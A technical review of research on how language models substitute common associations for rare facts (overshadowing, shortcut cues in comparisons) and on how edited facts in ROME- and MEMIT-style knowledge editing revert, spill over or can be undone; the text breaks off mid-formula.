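Zhang and colleagues study pairs of statements that share most of their words. In one of their illustrations, "Happy New" continues with "Year" and "Happy Groundhog" with "Day". If training contains the first far more often, a model may continue "Happy Groundhog" with "Year". They measure this with the *relative hallucination rate*:

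R = p(common answer | rare question) / p(common answer | common question)

Suppose a model outputs "Year" 30% of the time after "Happy Groundhog" and 90% of the time after "Happy New". Then R is 0.30 / 0.90, or about 0.33. Dividing by the second rate corrects for models that have not fully learned even the common answer.

They relate R to three quantities. *Relative popularity*, P, is the number of training examples of the common statement divided by the number of the rare one. *Relative length*, L, compares the whole question with the part that distinguishes it:

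L = (length of shared part + length of distinguishing part) / length of distinguishing part

In "A famous singer in North Korea is", the distinguishing part is "singer" and the other six words are shared, so L = (6 + 1) / 1 = 7. A longer description of the singer would lower L. The third quantity, S, is the number of parameters in the model.

According to their *log-linear law*, R rises in a straight line with the logarithm of each quantity while the other two stay fixed:

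R(P) = α log(P / P₀)

The constants α and P₀ come from fitting the data, and L and S have equations of the same form. Because the equation is logarithmic, raising the popularity ratio from 5:1 to 10:1 adds as much to R as raising it from 50:1 to 100:1. The line can describe only a middle range, because a logarithm grows without limit and R cannot exceed 1, the value for a model that always recalls the common answer.

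### From random tokens to invented facts

To control popularity exactly, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on sequences of random tokens. They varied P from 2 to 100, L from 1 to 100 and model size from 160 million to 13 billion parameters. R rose with the logarithm of each, as the law predicts. The training set was far smaller than the 300 billion tokens that the Pythia models normally train on, though the paper gives its size as 19.6 million tokens in one place and 1.96 million in another.

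They then fine-tuned existing models on invented facts about times, places, gender, arithmetic and other subjects. In one group, five unrelated events all had "Dubai" as their location, and a sixth, about a company moving its headquarters from Paris to London, had "Istanbul". The law fitted on random tokens predicted the error rates with an average relative error of 8.0%, equivalent to predicting 54% when the true rate is 50%.

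This is a good result for a law fitted on random sequences, but the invented facts have the same design, with fixed ratios of common to rare examples. Nothing about the sixth event suggests Istanbul either, so a model can only get it right by memorising the exception. A model that answers "Dubai" may not have learned the exception.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) found evidence for this in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, which tracked overshadowing during training. They trained Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on similar random sequences. Overshadowing often climbed to nearly 100% early in training and eventually fell to 0%. At first, the common statements cause most of the training error, so the model mainly learns those. Once it has learned them, the rare statements account for more of the remaining error, and the model learns them too.

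As overshadowing receded, some heads began to give the distinguishing token more than 20% of their attention, the share it would get if attention were split evenly across a five-token prompt. When overshadowing grew, some of these heads no longer mattered for the answer. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that a model must learn to use the distinguishing word before it can give the rare answer.

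### Does the law predict errors about real entities?

Nobody seems to have tested the law's predictions on real entities. Zhang and colleagues came closest with OLMo-7B, an open model whose training text, Dolma, is public. They asked it five questions with two conditions each and counted how often the relevant groups appear in Dolma. For example, when they asked for outstanding male nurses, the answers included footballers and a woman. The dominant group in that question appears in Dolma about 22 times as often as the other. But five chosen questions cannot show whether R follows the logarithm of P.

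The counts are unreliable. For female AI scientists, the recorded ratio of men to women was 431 to 0, so P cannot be calculated. The count presumably missed many mentions, because OLMo's answer included Fei-Fei Li, a well-known woman in the field, as well as two men. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that precisely measuring the popularity of real-world knowledge is an open problem.

L has a similar problem. If "famous singer", rather than "singer" alone, distinguishes the North Korean question, L falls from 7 to 3.5. The experimenter decides which tokens random sequences share, but a real question can resemble many common ones in different ways.

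Larger models make similar mistakes. GPT-4o correctly gave a dead cat in Schrödinger's box a 0% chance of being alive, but answered 50% when a longer prompt described the experiment in more detail. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a larger L. The extra details also made the prompt more like the familiar thought experiment, so length may not be the cause. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) similarly suggests that GPT-4o makes errors when it relies on a shorter sequence of words that is more common in training than the full question.

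In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) did fit a law to real items, but it predicts how accurate a model's scholarly references will be, not whether a more common answer will replace them. They asked models for ten references on each of 24 topics and checked the references against databases. Across 16 models of 1 to 405 billion parameters, model size and the number of published works on the topic explained 60% of the variation in the references' quality. Their curve is S-shaped, so it levels off at both ends, unlike Zhang and colleagues' line.

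### CoDA: finding the word that had too little effect

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy called CoDA, which changes how a model chooses its next token and needs no further training. It masks the question's tokens one at a time and compares the model's predictions with and without each one. If the predictions still favour the same answers when "singer" is missing, "singer" is probably overshadowed. CoDA then scores each plausible answer y by how much the full question X favours it over the masked question X′:

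score(y) = log p(y | X) − log p(y | X′)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model gives Kim Jong Un a probability of 0.40 with the full question and 0.60 without "singer", and gives a real singer 0.10 and 0.01. Kim scores ln(0.40 / 0.60) = −0.41 and the singer scores ln(0.10 / 0.01) = 2.30, so the singer becomes the answer. CoDA considers only tokens with at least 1% of the top token's probability, because an absurd answer could otherwise win if the ratio between its two tiny probabilities were large. A separate rule handles answers that are plausible only with the full question.

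The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers with ordinary decoding, which picks the most probable token, and with CoDA.

| Benchmark and task | Llama-2-7B chat: ordinary / CoDA | Mistral-7B: ordinary / CoDA |
|---|---|---|
| MemoTrap: proverbs | 28.8 / 41.9 | 31.3 / 42.5 |
| MemoTrap: translation | 47.5 / 56.2 | 49.4 / 58.6 |
| MemoTrap: hate speech | 9.0 / 16.0 | 14.0 / 22.0 |
| MemoTrap: history of science | 33.4 / 38.9 | 36.7 / 43.7 |
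| NQ-Swap | 8.5 / 26.8 | 12.6 / 27.7 |
| Overshadow: times of events | 41.4 / 65.0 | 39.5 / 61.2 |
| Overshadow: synthetic | 20.8 / 46.8 | 21.6 / 49.5 |

The paper's headline gains of 13.1 points on MemoTrap, 18.3 on NQ-Swap and 27.9 on Overshadow are the best single result for each benchmark. CoDA made little difference on general tests with Llama-2-7B. It lowered scores by 1.8 points on HellaSwag and 1.5 on MMLU, and raised them by 0.3 to 2.2 points on three others.

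A model scores well on MemoTrap and NQ-Swap by following the prompt over what it has stored. MemoTrap includes, for example, a prompt to end "Actions speak louder than" with "thoughts", and NQ-Swap replaces the right answer in a document with a random one. CoDA strengthens whatever part of the prompt the model gives little weight, whether or not that part should decide the answer. In the earlier example about a French film, it might strengthen "Honda" and make "Japanese" even more likely. Zhang and colleagues did not test CoDA on irrelevant context of that kind.

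### Which river is longer?

A model can also give the wrong answer when it has stored everything it needs. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters to compare pairs of things, such as which of two rivers is longer. The questions covered ten attributes, including the heights of buildings and the hotness of peppers. They also asked for each number separately, which gave them three measures:

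- *pairwise accuracy*, how often the model picks the right member of the pair,
- *numerical accuracy*, how often the model's own two numbers put the pair in the right order,
- *internal consistency*, how often the model's choice agrees with its own numbers.

Numerical accuracy was consistently well above pairwise accuracy, so the models often got a comparison wrong despite having stored enough to get it right. The smallest models were barely better than chance at the comparisons. The scoring somewhat favoured numerical accuracy, though. For each entity, Lehmann and colleagues used the model's most confident answer from three wordings, and if an answer contained several numbers, they took the one closest to the truth.

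To find out what the models relied on instead, they built a balanced set of questions in which each cue pointed to the right answer half the time, independently of the others. They then divided a model's accuracy when a cue pointed to the right answer by its accuracy when the cue pointed to the wrong one. A ratio of 1 means the cue had no effect, while a ratio of 2 could mean accuracies of 66% and 33%.

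| Cue | Accuracy ratio |
|---|---|
| Order in which the question names the pair | Almost 2 in Qwen3-1.7B; the strongest surface cue in all models |
| Popularity, measured by page views | About 1.1 to 1.25 |
| Association with words such as "longest" | About 1.05 to 1.15 |
| The model's own numbers | Around 1.5 in the largest models |

The third cue comes from word vectors, which reflect how often words appear in similar contexts. The vector for the Mystic River (113 km) is closer to "longest" than the vector for the Bega River (256 km) is, so a model that relied on this association would wrongly choose the Mystic as the longer river.

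Lehmann and colleagues then trained a simple statistical model to predict each language model's choices from these surface cues alone. Its accuracy averaged 59 to 70%, depending on the language model. For the smallest language models, the cues predicted choices better than the models' own numbers did. For larger models, the numbers were better predictors, but only slightly.

Surprisingly, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave more accurate numbers than some much larger models but were worse at comparing. Models with 32 billion parameters tended to follow their numbers when these were reliable and the cues when the numbers were not, while models with 7 to 8 billion parameters did not switch in this way.

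One sign of this is the gap between a model's two numbers. When the gap is large, the model can still rank them correctly even if both are somewhat wrong. Lehmann and colleagues compared cases where a model followed its numbers despite conflicting cues with cases where it followed the cues instead. In the 1-billion-parameter models, the average gap differed by only about 0.04 standard deviations between the two groups. In the 32-billion-parameter models, it was about 0.79 standard deviations larger when the model followed its numbers.

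Lehmann and colleagues suggest that larger models choose strategically between knowledge and shortcuts, but a weighted sum of the two could produce the same pattern without any such choice. If a larger model gives its numbers more weight, only a wide gap between them will outweigh the cues. The researchers examined only outputs, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

Step-by-step reasoning raised pairwise accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points in three Qwen3 models and internal consistency by about as much. It made the effect of the surface cues negligible in the two larger models, but the order of mention still mattered in the smallest.

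In their written reasoning, models often either seemed to choose an answer first and then produce numbers to justify it, or gave numbers that differed from their direct answers. For example, when asked directly, Qwen3-32B put Mount Davis at 2,160 metres and Grand Colombier at 1,686, which is the wrong order. While reasoning, it put them at about 1,482 and 1,547 metres and correctly chose Mount Davis as the lower one, though Mount Davis is only 979 metres high.

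### Are wrong answers more popular than right ones?

If common associations cause errors, wrong answers should tend to be better known than the right ones. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, tested this with questions about films' directors, songs' performers and basketball players' birthplaces. They measured an entity's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it, and the association between two entities by the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers that were more popular than the right answer, then the percentage that appeared with the entity in the question more often than the right answer did.

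| Model | Directors | Performers | Birthplaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 55.7 / 10.1 | 44.8 / 15.9 | 68.7 / 33.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 64.2 / 9.6 | 56.1 / 12.0 | 78.2 / 42.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.1 / 4.7 | 59.6 / 9.5 | 73.1 / 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 47.8 / 4.5 | 43.7 / 9.3 | 78.8 / 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 55.1 / 5.7 | 51.6 / 9.1 | 79.4 / 40.6 |

The pattern is clear only for birthplaces. For directors and performers, the wrong answer was more popular than the right one in roughly half the cases, about what one would expect if popularity made no difference. The wrong directors ChatGPT named were much less known than the right ones, with a median of 5 language editions against 21. The wrong director or performer also seldom appeared with the film or song more often than the right one did.

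The models were also least accurate on birthplaces. The five models in the table answered only 4 to 13% of these questions correctly, and ChatGPT answered 35%. Only 13% of ChatGPT's wrong birthplaces were distinct answers, so it often repeated the same cities. It seems to have filled gaps with well-known cities. That would also fit the earlier result that the models did not generally favor the more famous of two similar scientists. By contrast, in many models a false statement about a capital overrides the stored answer less often for common countries than for rare ones, but popularity there refers to the country in the question rather than the wrong answer.

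Popularity was also linked to how confident the models were. Among wrong answers about films and songs, the models usually gave higher probabilities to those that appeared more often with the entity in the question. In the Qwen2.5 models, this link did not weaken between 7 and 32 billion parameters. Ni and colleagues point out that all these results are correlations, based on Wikipedia because the models' training data is not public.

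### Does overshadowing get worse in larger models?

Zhang and colleagues found that overshadowing increases with model size, and suggest that larger models compress common patterns more efficiently at the expense of rare exceptions. Lehmann and colleagues found that larger models make better use of what they have stored. These results concern different stages, so they need not conflict. Zhang and colleagues measured how a model generalises from a small, unbalanced training set, and counted errors whether or not the model had learned the rare fact. Lehmann and colleagues asked fully trained models for the relevant numbers and checked whether the models' choices agreed with those numbers.

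A larger model could therefore be quicker to apply a common pattern where it doesn't belong, yet rely more on a rare fact after learning it. Huang and colleagues' results support this. In their larger models, common patterns began to overshadow rare facts earlier, but the models also recovered faster, so whether a larger model looks better or worse depends on when training stops. Zhang and colleagues trained their models to convergence, and it is unclear why those models did not recover in the same way. Their larger models also came from several families, so size was not the only difference.

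The cues also differ. The strongest surface cue in the river study was the order of the two names, which has no counterpart in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Popularity and word association are closer to overshadowing, and both still influenced the 32-billion-parameter models, which did better mainly because they relied more on their own numbers.

Smith and colleagues cite work showing that larger models know more, which leaves fewer gaps for common associations to fill. But in Huang and colleagues' experiments, models recovered only after many passes over the same small dataset. Huang and colleagues suggest that real training data is too large and varied for a model to learn every rare fact that thoroughly, so overshadowing could last much longer, even though larger models recover faster.

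## Edited facts that revert in context: Tim Cook and the iPhone

*Knowledge editing* replaces a fact that a model has stored by changing a small part of its weights. This takes much less compute than retraining, but context can also override an edited fact. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an edited model completes "Tim Cook, who works for" with "Amazon" instead of "Apple". When the question "Who's in charge of developing the iPhone?" comes before the same prompt, the model's completion is "Apple" again.

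The question names neither Cook nor Apple, so it overrides the edited fact by association. Researchers mostly test editing with false facts like this one because the model can't have learned them already.

### How an edit changes the weights

The two best-known editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, treat an MLP layer as a store of *keys* and *values*. The first half of the layer turns the incoming vector into a key. The second half is a matrix of weights, W, which turns the key k into the layer's output, the value v:

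Wk = v

At the last token of "Tim Cook", the key identifies Cook, and the value adds information about him to the residual stream. An edit should change the value W returns for Cook's key without changing the values for other keys.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* and chose where to edit the model based on a patching experiment on GPT-2 XL. Scrambling the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector, at the last token of the name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points, and most of that effect came through the MLP layers.

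ROME first computes Cook's key, k\*. It runs the model on about 50 short random texts, each followed by Cook's name, and averages the keys at the last token. It then searches for a value, v\*, that would make the model answer "Amazon" if the layer produced it at that position. The search minimises the sum of two terms:

L(z) = average of [−log p(Amazon | random text + "Tim Cook works for")] + KL("Tim Cook is a")

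Here z is the candidate value. The first term is small when "Amazon" is likely after all the random texts. The second term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that measures how much z changes the model's predictions after "Tim Cook is a". It penalizes values that turn Cook into something other than a businessman.

The last step changes the matrix. If K and V hold the keys and values that the layer already stores, the new matrix Ŵ should

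minimise ‖ŴK − V‖ subject to Ŵk\* = v\*

The solution is

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

where C = KKᵀ, which ROME estimates from Wikipedia text. The factor v\* − Wk\* is the difference between the value we want and the one the layer gives now. The rest of the added term determines how much of that difference any other key k receives:

strength(k) = (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The strength is 1 for k\* itself and should be close to 0 for an unrelated name. One way context might weaken an edit is by changing the key at "Cook", which depends on the words before it. If the question about the iPhone moved the key so that its strength was 0.7, the layer would apply only 70% of the change.

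Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to thousands of facts at once. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out, the main difference is that ROME requires the new value exactly, while MEMIT only minimises the squared error over old and new facts together:

minimise Σ ‖Ŵk − v‖² over old facts + Σ ‖Ŵk − v‖² over new facts

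The solution is again a formula. If the columns of K₁ are the new keys and R is the error that the old weights make on them, the matrix changes by

Δ = RK₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

where C₀ stands for the old keys, with a weight that sets how strongly to protect them. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J these are layers 3 to 8. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the difference, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT's success rate was 96.7%, compared with 21.0% for ROME applied one fact at a time.

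### Words linked to the old answer

Both methods put random text before the name so that the edit will hold in different contexts. But random text is rarely related to iPhones. Park and colleagues therefore built a benchmark called CHED, which puts a related sentence before each edited fact.

The benchmark starts from CounterFact and uses Wikidata, a public database of facts, to find everything directly linked to the subject, the old answer or the new answer. For an edit that changes Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer, "Magic Johnson" is linked to the subject, "FIBA" to the old answer and "football" to the new one. GPT-4o mini then wrote a sentence of at most 20 words containing each chosen word. The benchmark covers 21,782 facts and has 314,385 such sentences, plus a similar number that contain the subject or one of the answers.

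Rare words linked to the old answer interfered with edits more than common ones did. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, MEMIT succeeded on 90.9% of edits with no prefix, 88.0% after sentences with common linked words, and 72.7% after sentences with rare ones. In a separate test on 5,000 facts, Park and colleagues compared six rules for selecting the words and adopted the most damaging one for CHED. That rule took the ten rarest linked words and kept the five closest in meaning to the old answer, which lowered the success rate to 69.1%. CHED is therefore a stress test, and an ordinary related sentence would probably do less harm.

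The main test applied 1,000 edits with each method. The table gives the percentage of edits that succeeded without a prefix, after a sentence containing a word linked to the old answer, and after a sentence containing the old answer itself.

| Method | Llama-3-8B: none / linked word / old answer | Mistral-7B: none / linked word / old answer |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 90.9 / 72.7 / 46.4 | 86.5 / 71.0 / 50.5 |
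| PMET | 79.1 / 57.6 / 36.0 | 81.6 / 56.7 / 41.5 |
| JEEP | 73.5 / 56.0 / 35.9 | 73.7 / 35.1 / 21.2 |
| EMMET | 94.2 / 90.5 / 78.0 | 83.1 / 74.3 / 61.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 73.7 / 63.7 / 67.0 | 55.3 / 36.9 / 36.6 |
| CoRE | 92.4 / 83.1 / 55.4 | 88.3 / 79.8 / 63.0 |

PMET, JEEP and EMMET are successors to MEMIT, and CoRE is Park and colleagues' own method. EMMET looks the most robust in Llama, but it cut the model's average score on five general tests from 49.9 to 7.4.

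An edit counted as successful only if the new answer appeared in the next 50 tokens and the old one did not, so these percentages don't measure how often the old answer came back. An edit would fail if the model wrote "Amazon" and mentioned Apple two sentences later, or if it named neither. With a limit of ten tokens, MEMIT's success rate after the linked words was 86.5%. In many of the main test's failures, then, the model may have given the new answer first and brought up the old one later.

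Prefixes with sentences about the new answer make the test too easy. When the prefix contained the new answer, even the unedited Llama model produced it 40.1% of the time, presumably by copying, so MEMIT's 93.6% in that condition is not all due to the edit.

### How "Apple" comes back

In the Tim Cook example, "iPhone" receives more attention from the final position than any other word in the prefix. Park and colleagues found that this was common. When they averaged attention over all layers and heads, the linked word ranked first among the words of its sentence clearly more often than the 21% expected by chance. The linked word by itself lowered the success rate about as much as the full sentence did.

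When the researchers applied the model's final scoring step to its intermediate layers, "Apple" gradually emerged in the later ones. Neither observation shows that attention to "iPhone" causes "Apple" to return, because the researchers didn't block that attention and check whether the answer changed.

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) provide better causal evidence in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*. They edited a model to name Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden as president of the United States, and it reverted to Biden when the prompt began with the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" Their other prefixes repeated the old answer or gave its Wikipedia summary. All of these prefixes point to the old answer more directly than a mention of the iPhone does.

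They copied internal vectors from a run with the prefix into a run without it. Vectors copied at the last token of the subject lowered the new answer's probability, mainly in the early layers. Vectors copied at the final position made the old answer more likely than the new one, but only in later layers. The old answer did not overtake the new one at the subject in the early layers, so it must have arrived afterwards. Certain late attention layers raised its probability sharply.

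The prefix seems to weaken the enrichment that should deliver the new answer, much as false statements did in Paraselli and colleagues' study. It also seems to help later attention retrieve the old answer, which the edit left somewhere in the model. In the additive picture, these effects lower the score for "Amazon" and raise the score for "Apple".

With a Wikipedia summary of the old answer in its context, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reverted to that answer in 35 to 73% of Xie and colleagues' test cases, depending on the editing method. They built the test from cases that were known to revert, so the figures are useful for comparing methods but are weak evidence of how often edits fail in general.

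### The same sentence from a user

Most people meet a model in a chat, where the earlier text is often their own. Park and colleagues compared plain text with the same text formatted as a user's message, this time scoring only the first ten tokens. These are MEMIT's success rates for the sentences linked to the old answer:

| Text before the edited fact | Plain text | User's message |
|---|---|---|
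| Sentence with the linked word | 86.5% | 73.9% |
| Same sentence with a random word instead | 88.2% | 85.2% |
| Random sentence | 92.4% | 87.4% |

Replacing the word linked to the old answer with a random one raised the score by only 1.7 points in plain text, but by 11.3 points in a user's message. The chat format lowers the score somewhat whatever the content, since even random sentences reduced it by 5 points more there than in plain text. But the association with the old answer has a much larger effect when it comes from the user.

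Park and colleagues suspect that training models to please users makes them focus too much on what users write. That seems plausible, but the experiment can't distinguish it from a simpler explanation. A chat model normally responds to a user's message, so it may treat a remark about iPhones as the topic of its reply, whereas the same remark in plain text would just be earlier text.

### What CoRE recovers

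CoRE keeps MEMIT's weight update and changes how it finds the new value. Instead of random texts, it uses prefixes built from the subject, the old answer and the new answer, so the search has to find a value that yields "Amazon" even with "Apple" nearby. It also adds a penalty for internal vectors that vary between prefixes:

penalty = λ / (LD) × Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

The sum runs over every pair of prefixes and every layer involved. L is the number of layers, D is the length of each vector, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, an edit can fit each prefix separately, and the differences between prefixes grow.

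In Llama, CoRE reduced the loss caused by linked words from 18.2 points to 9.3. Most of the improvement came from the better prefixes, which alone raised the success rate from 72.7% to 80.1%. The penalty added another 3 points. In user messages, CoRE's success rate was 84.9%, compared with 73.9% for MEMIT.

CoRE helped less when the prefix contained the old answer. Llama still lost 37 points with CoRE, compared with 44.5 with MEMIT. CoRE also did not reduce the damage that 1,000 edits cause to other facts. It scored 34.8 for leaving them unchanged, practically the same as MEMIT's 34.7 and well below the unedited model's 48.1. *SUIT* (2025) describes another editing method that does better on CHED than the methods it is compared with, though CoRE may not be among them.

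### Edits that yield to doubt

A user can also challenge an edited answer directly. In *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models* (Ma, Ju and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 played a user who talked to an edited Llama-2-7B-chat for up to five turns and tried to expose confusion without giving away the answer. Human judges read the dialogues about 50 edits that had initially succeeded. In 38% of cases the model returned to the old answer, and in another 22% it retracted the new answer without settling on either one.

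Ma and colleagues also wrote two fixed prompts. In the first, they tell the model that the answer must be something else and ask it to reconsider. In the second, they state the old answer, add a scripted reply in which the model apologizes and gives in, and then ask again. The second prompt is hardly a fair test of doubt, because the model is given the old answer and appears to have already agreed with it.

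Across both prompts, edits to the 7-billion-parameter model survived in 16.9% of cases with ROME and 24.2% with MEMIT, although both methods had succeeded 99.9% of the time when the prompt expressed no doubt. The old answer appeared in 40.7% of cases with ROME and 33.9% with MEMIT. At least 42% of the ROME outputs therefore contained neither answer, so much of the failure was not a return to the old answer. In the 13-billion-parameter model, edits survived in 44.8% of cases with ROME and 58.7% with MEMIT.

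Two later studies repeated the prompts separately. *SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) used 150 edits, and *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) used 120. The table shows how often Llama-2-7B kept the new answer, with the 2025 result first.

| Method | Prompt that only expresses doubt | Prompt that names the old answer |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 1% / 3% | 23% / 41% |
| MEMIT | – / 12% | – / 54% |
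| New fact stated in the prompt, no weight change | 0% / 0% | 4% / 5% |
| SAKE | 92% / 92% | 99% / 96% |
| MEGA | – / 100% | – / 97% |

Oddly, ROME's edits survived the harsher prompt more often. Scialanga and colleagues note that the first prompt is repetitive and often makes models repeat their input, so the low scores in that column may have little to do with doubt. In GPT-2 XL, ROME did better on the first prompt in both studies. The difference between 23% and 41% for the same model and prompt is another reason not to draw much from any single figure.

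SAKE and MEGA, which Cao and colleagues introduced, do not change the model's weights. They check whether a prompt resembles the edited question and, if it does, shift the model's internal vectors towards those that go with the new answer. This makes them very resistant to prompts that would otherwise bring back the old answer. They are presumably just as resistant when a user correctly says that an edit is wrong or out of date.

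It is also unclear how much of this weakness comes from editing. In Jeripity Venkata's experiments, unedited models often changed their answers too. Ma and colleagues show one dialogue in which the unedited model kept its answer. To know whether edited facts are unusually fragile, we would need to test the same doubt prompts on many unedited facts.

### Edits that spill onto other entities

An edit can also affect facts it was not meant to change. After a model is edited to place the Eiffel Tower in New York, the text "Eiffel Tower is located in New York. The Louvre Museum is located in" may lead it to put the Louvre in New York too. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues drew attention to this kind of failure in 2023 with the CounterFact+ benchmark. In *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025), Wang, Tang and colleagues looked for its cause.

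They measured how often the true answer remained more probable than the edited one, both for other subjects after the edited fact and for unrelated questions about the edited subject, such as the colour of the Eiffel Tower.

| Model | Another subject, after the edited fact: unedited / ROME / MEMIT | Unrelated question about the edited subject: unedited / ROME / MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 62.0% / 30.4% / 38.0% | 79.7% / 11.9% / 25.8% |
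| Llama-3-8B | 64.3% / 52.2% / 30.6% | 92.7% / 29.4% / 17.4% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 58.3% / 8.8% / 16.2% | 83.8% / 15.1% / 35.2% |

A test that never mentions the Eiffel Tower would miss nearly all of this. When the prompt contained only the question about the Louvre, GPT-J scored 82.4% unedited and 80.3% after editing with ROME. Adding the false sentence alone lowered the unedited model's score to 62.0%, and the edit accounts for the further drop to 30.4%.

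Wang and colleagues attribute the spillover to *attention drift*, in which some heads at the final position attend far more to the edited name after an edit than before. The increase in the most affected heads correlated with the probability of the wrong answer, at 0.55 and 0.53 in the two tasks. When they replaced the attention weights in ten consecutive layers of the edited GPT-J with those from the unedited model, the wrong answer's probability fell by 54% in one task and 90% in the other.

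Their remedy adds a penalty to the search for the new value. The penalty applies only to attention heads that would attend to the edited name more than any head in the same layer did before the edit. With ROME in GPT-J, the remedy raised the score for other subjects from 30.4% to 49.4% but lowered the success rate on reworded questions from 99.6% to 96.4%.

This failure is close to the opposite of the one with the iPhone. The model reverts to "Apple" when the edited value has too little influence on the final position, and it places the Louvre in New York when the edited value has too much. A method that makes edits stronger could therefore fix the first failure and worsen the second. EMMET may be an example, as it kept 90.5% of its edits in Llama after linked words but scored only 14.7 for leaving other facts alone. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) argues that the extra attention is what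 makes edits work.

### Facts that need their original passage

New information usually arrives as an article rather than a single statement about one subject. The obvious way to teach a model an article is to fine-tune it to predict each next token, as in its original training. In *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B this way, then asked them about facts from different parts of each text.

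The later a fact appeared, the worse the models recalled it. One measure of overlap with the right answer fell by up to 56%. But when Zhou and colleagues restored the original preceding text before the question, after checking that it didn't contain the answer, the probability of the right answer almost recovered. The models had learned the later facts but needed the preceding text to recall them well, which the researchers call *context reliance*.

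Here the problem is missing rather than misleading context. If a text gives Lionel Messi's date of birth and then says that he won the 2022 World Cup, the model may learn to produce "World Cup" from both "Messi" and the words about his birth. A question that mentions only Messi then contains only part of the cue. Zhou and colleagues prove that a single training step can have this effect in a simplified transformer, where one relevant word and one incidental word receive almost all the attention. The proof shows how the dependence can arise, but real passages contain many more cues.

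The experiment does not rule out that any text about Messi could help a model recall facts about him, as related facts did in *Thinking to Recall*. Testing a different passage about him, of the same length, would show how much of the recovery depends on the original wording.

Two simple remedies failed. Training on separate sentences helped slightly with later facts but hurt earlier ones, possibly because words such as "he" no longer had anything to refer to. Training on paraphrases made recall worse throughout. This is surprising because Jang and colleagues found that practice with several forms of a statement made new facts easier to retrieve. However, a paraphrase of a whole article may still present the facts in the same surroundings.

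The method that Zhou and colleagues propose, COIN, trains the model to make the same prediction from the last few tokens as from the whole text:

alignment loss = average of KL( p(next token | all preceding tokens) ‖ p(next token | last k tokens) )

They report that it reduces context reliance by 45.2%. The gain in editing success is less certain, because the abstract gives 23.6% and the introduction gives 25.6%. The method could have trouble when a fact depends on something earlier in the text, such as the name that "he" refers to.

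### What a fair test of an edit should include

A fair test must first check that the model has stored the original answer, because otherwise that answer can't come back after the edit. Ma and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-chat gave CounterFact's original answer to 31.8% of the questions, or 57.0% with worked examples in the prompt. Many edits meant to replace a fact may therefore only add one, which is easier. The test should also include well-known subjects, because edits to the most-viewed subjects held up less well under rewording, scoring about 14 points below average for ROME and 11 for MEMIT.

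Tests of an edit should vary how the questions refer to the subject. When a passage about the subject came before the question, a model edited with MEMIT gave the new answer 81.2% of the time if the question used the subject's name, but 39.6% if it used a pronoun. The edit acts at the last token of the name, so answering a question about "him" depends on the model carrying the new fact over from an earlier mention.

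The most informative comparison asks the same question with no prefix, a neutral prefix, a prefix linked to the old answer, and a prefix linked to the new answer, each as plain text and as a user's message. The unedited model should be tested on the same prompts. Otherwise, an answer copied from the prefix can be mistaken for a successful edit, as partly happens when the prefix contains "Amazon". Scoring should cover more than the first few tokens of each response and separately count responses that contain only the new answer, only the old answer, both, or neither.

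The test should also include questions about *other* subjects, with the edited subject mentioned first. A fact learned from an article should be tested without the article, with the article's earlier text, and with a different text on the same topic.

Anyone planning many edits should also check how the model handles documents about facts that nobody edited. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reports that a series of edits can change how much a model relies on such documents, even when the usual checks on unrelated facts look normal. The damage was more obvious when 1,000 successive edits with AlphaEdit, a popular method, reduced Qwen2.5-7B's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, to the level of guessing.

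## What remains of the original fact after an edit: Marie Curie and radium

An edit can make a language model complete "Marie Curie discovered" with "krypton" instead of "radium". The model may have lost the original fact, or it may still store it but give "krypton" a higher score. The Tim Cook example suggests that the fact survives, because the old answer can return when the prompt mentions something linked to it. Researchers have tested this more directly by trying to undo edits without knowing which fact each one changed.

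### One mask for many edits

The Curie example comes from *One Mask to Rule Them All*, in which Holmov and colleagues asked how changing so few layers can work. ROME changes one layer and MEMIT changes a few neighbouring ones, but earlier research suggests that a model can recall a fact by several routes.

They looked for a *mask*, a grid of ones and zeros with one entry for each weight in the edited layer. Multiplying the weights by the mask sets some to zero and leaves the rest at their edited values. Each edit produces a different version of the layer, but the same mask had to work for all of them. If every edit depended on different weights, a mask trained on some edits would not reverse others.

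For the Curie edit, training adjusts the mask to minimise

loss = β × KL + max(0, share of weights removed − 0.10) + max(0, 3 − ln[p(radium) / p(krypton)])

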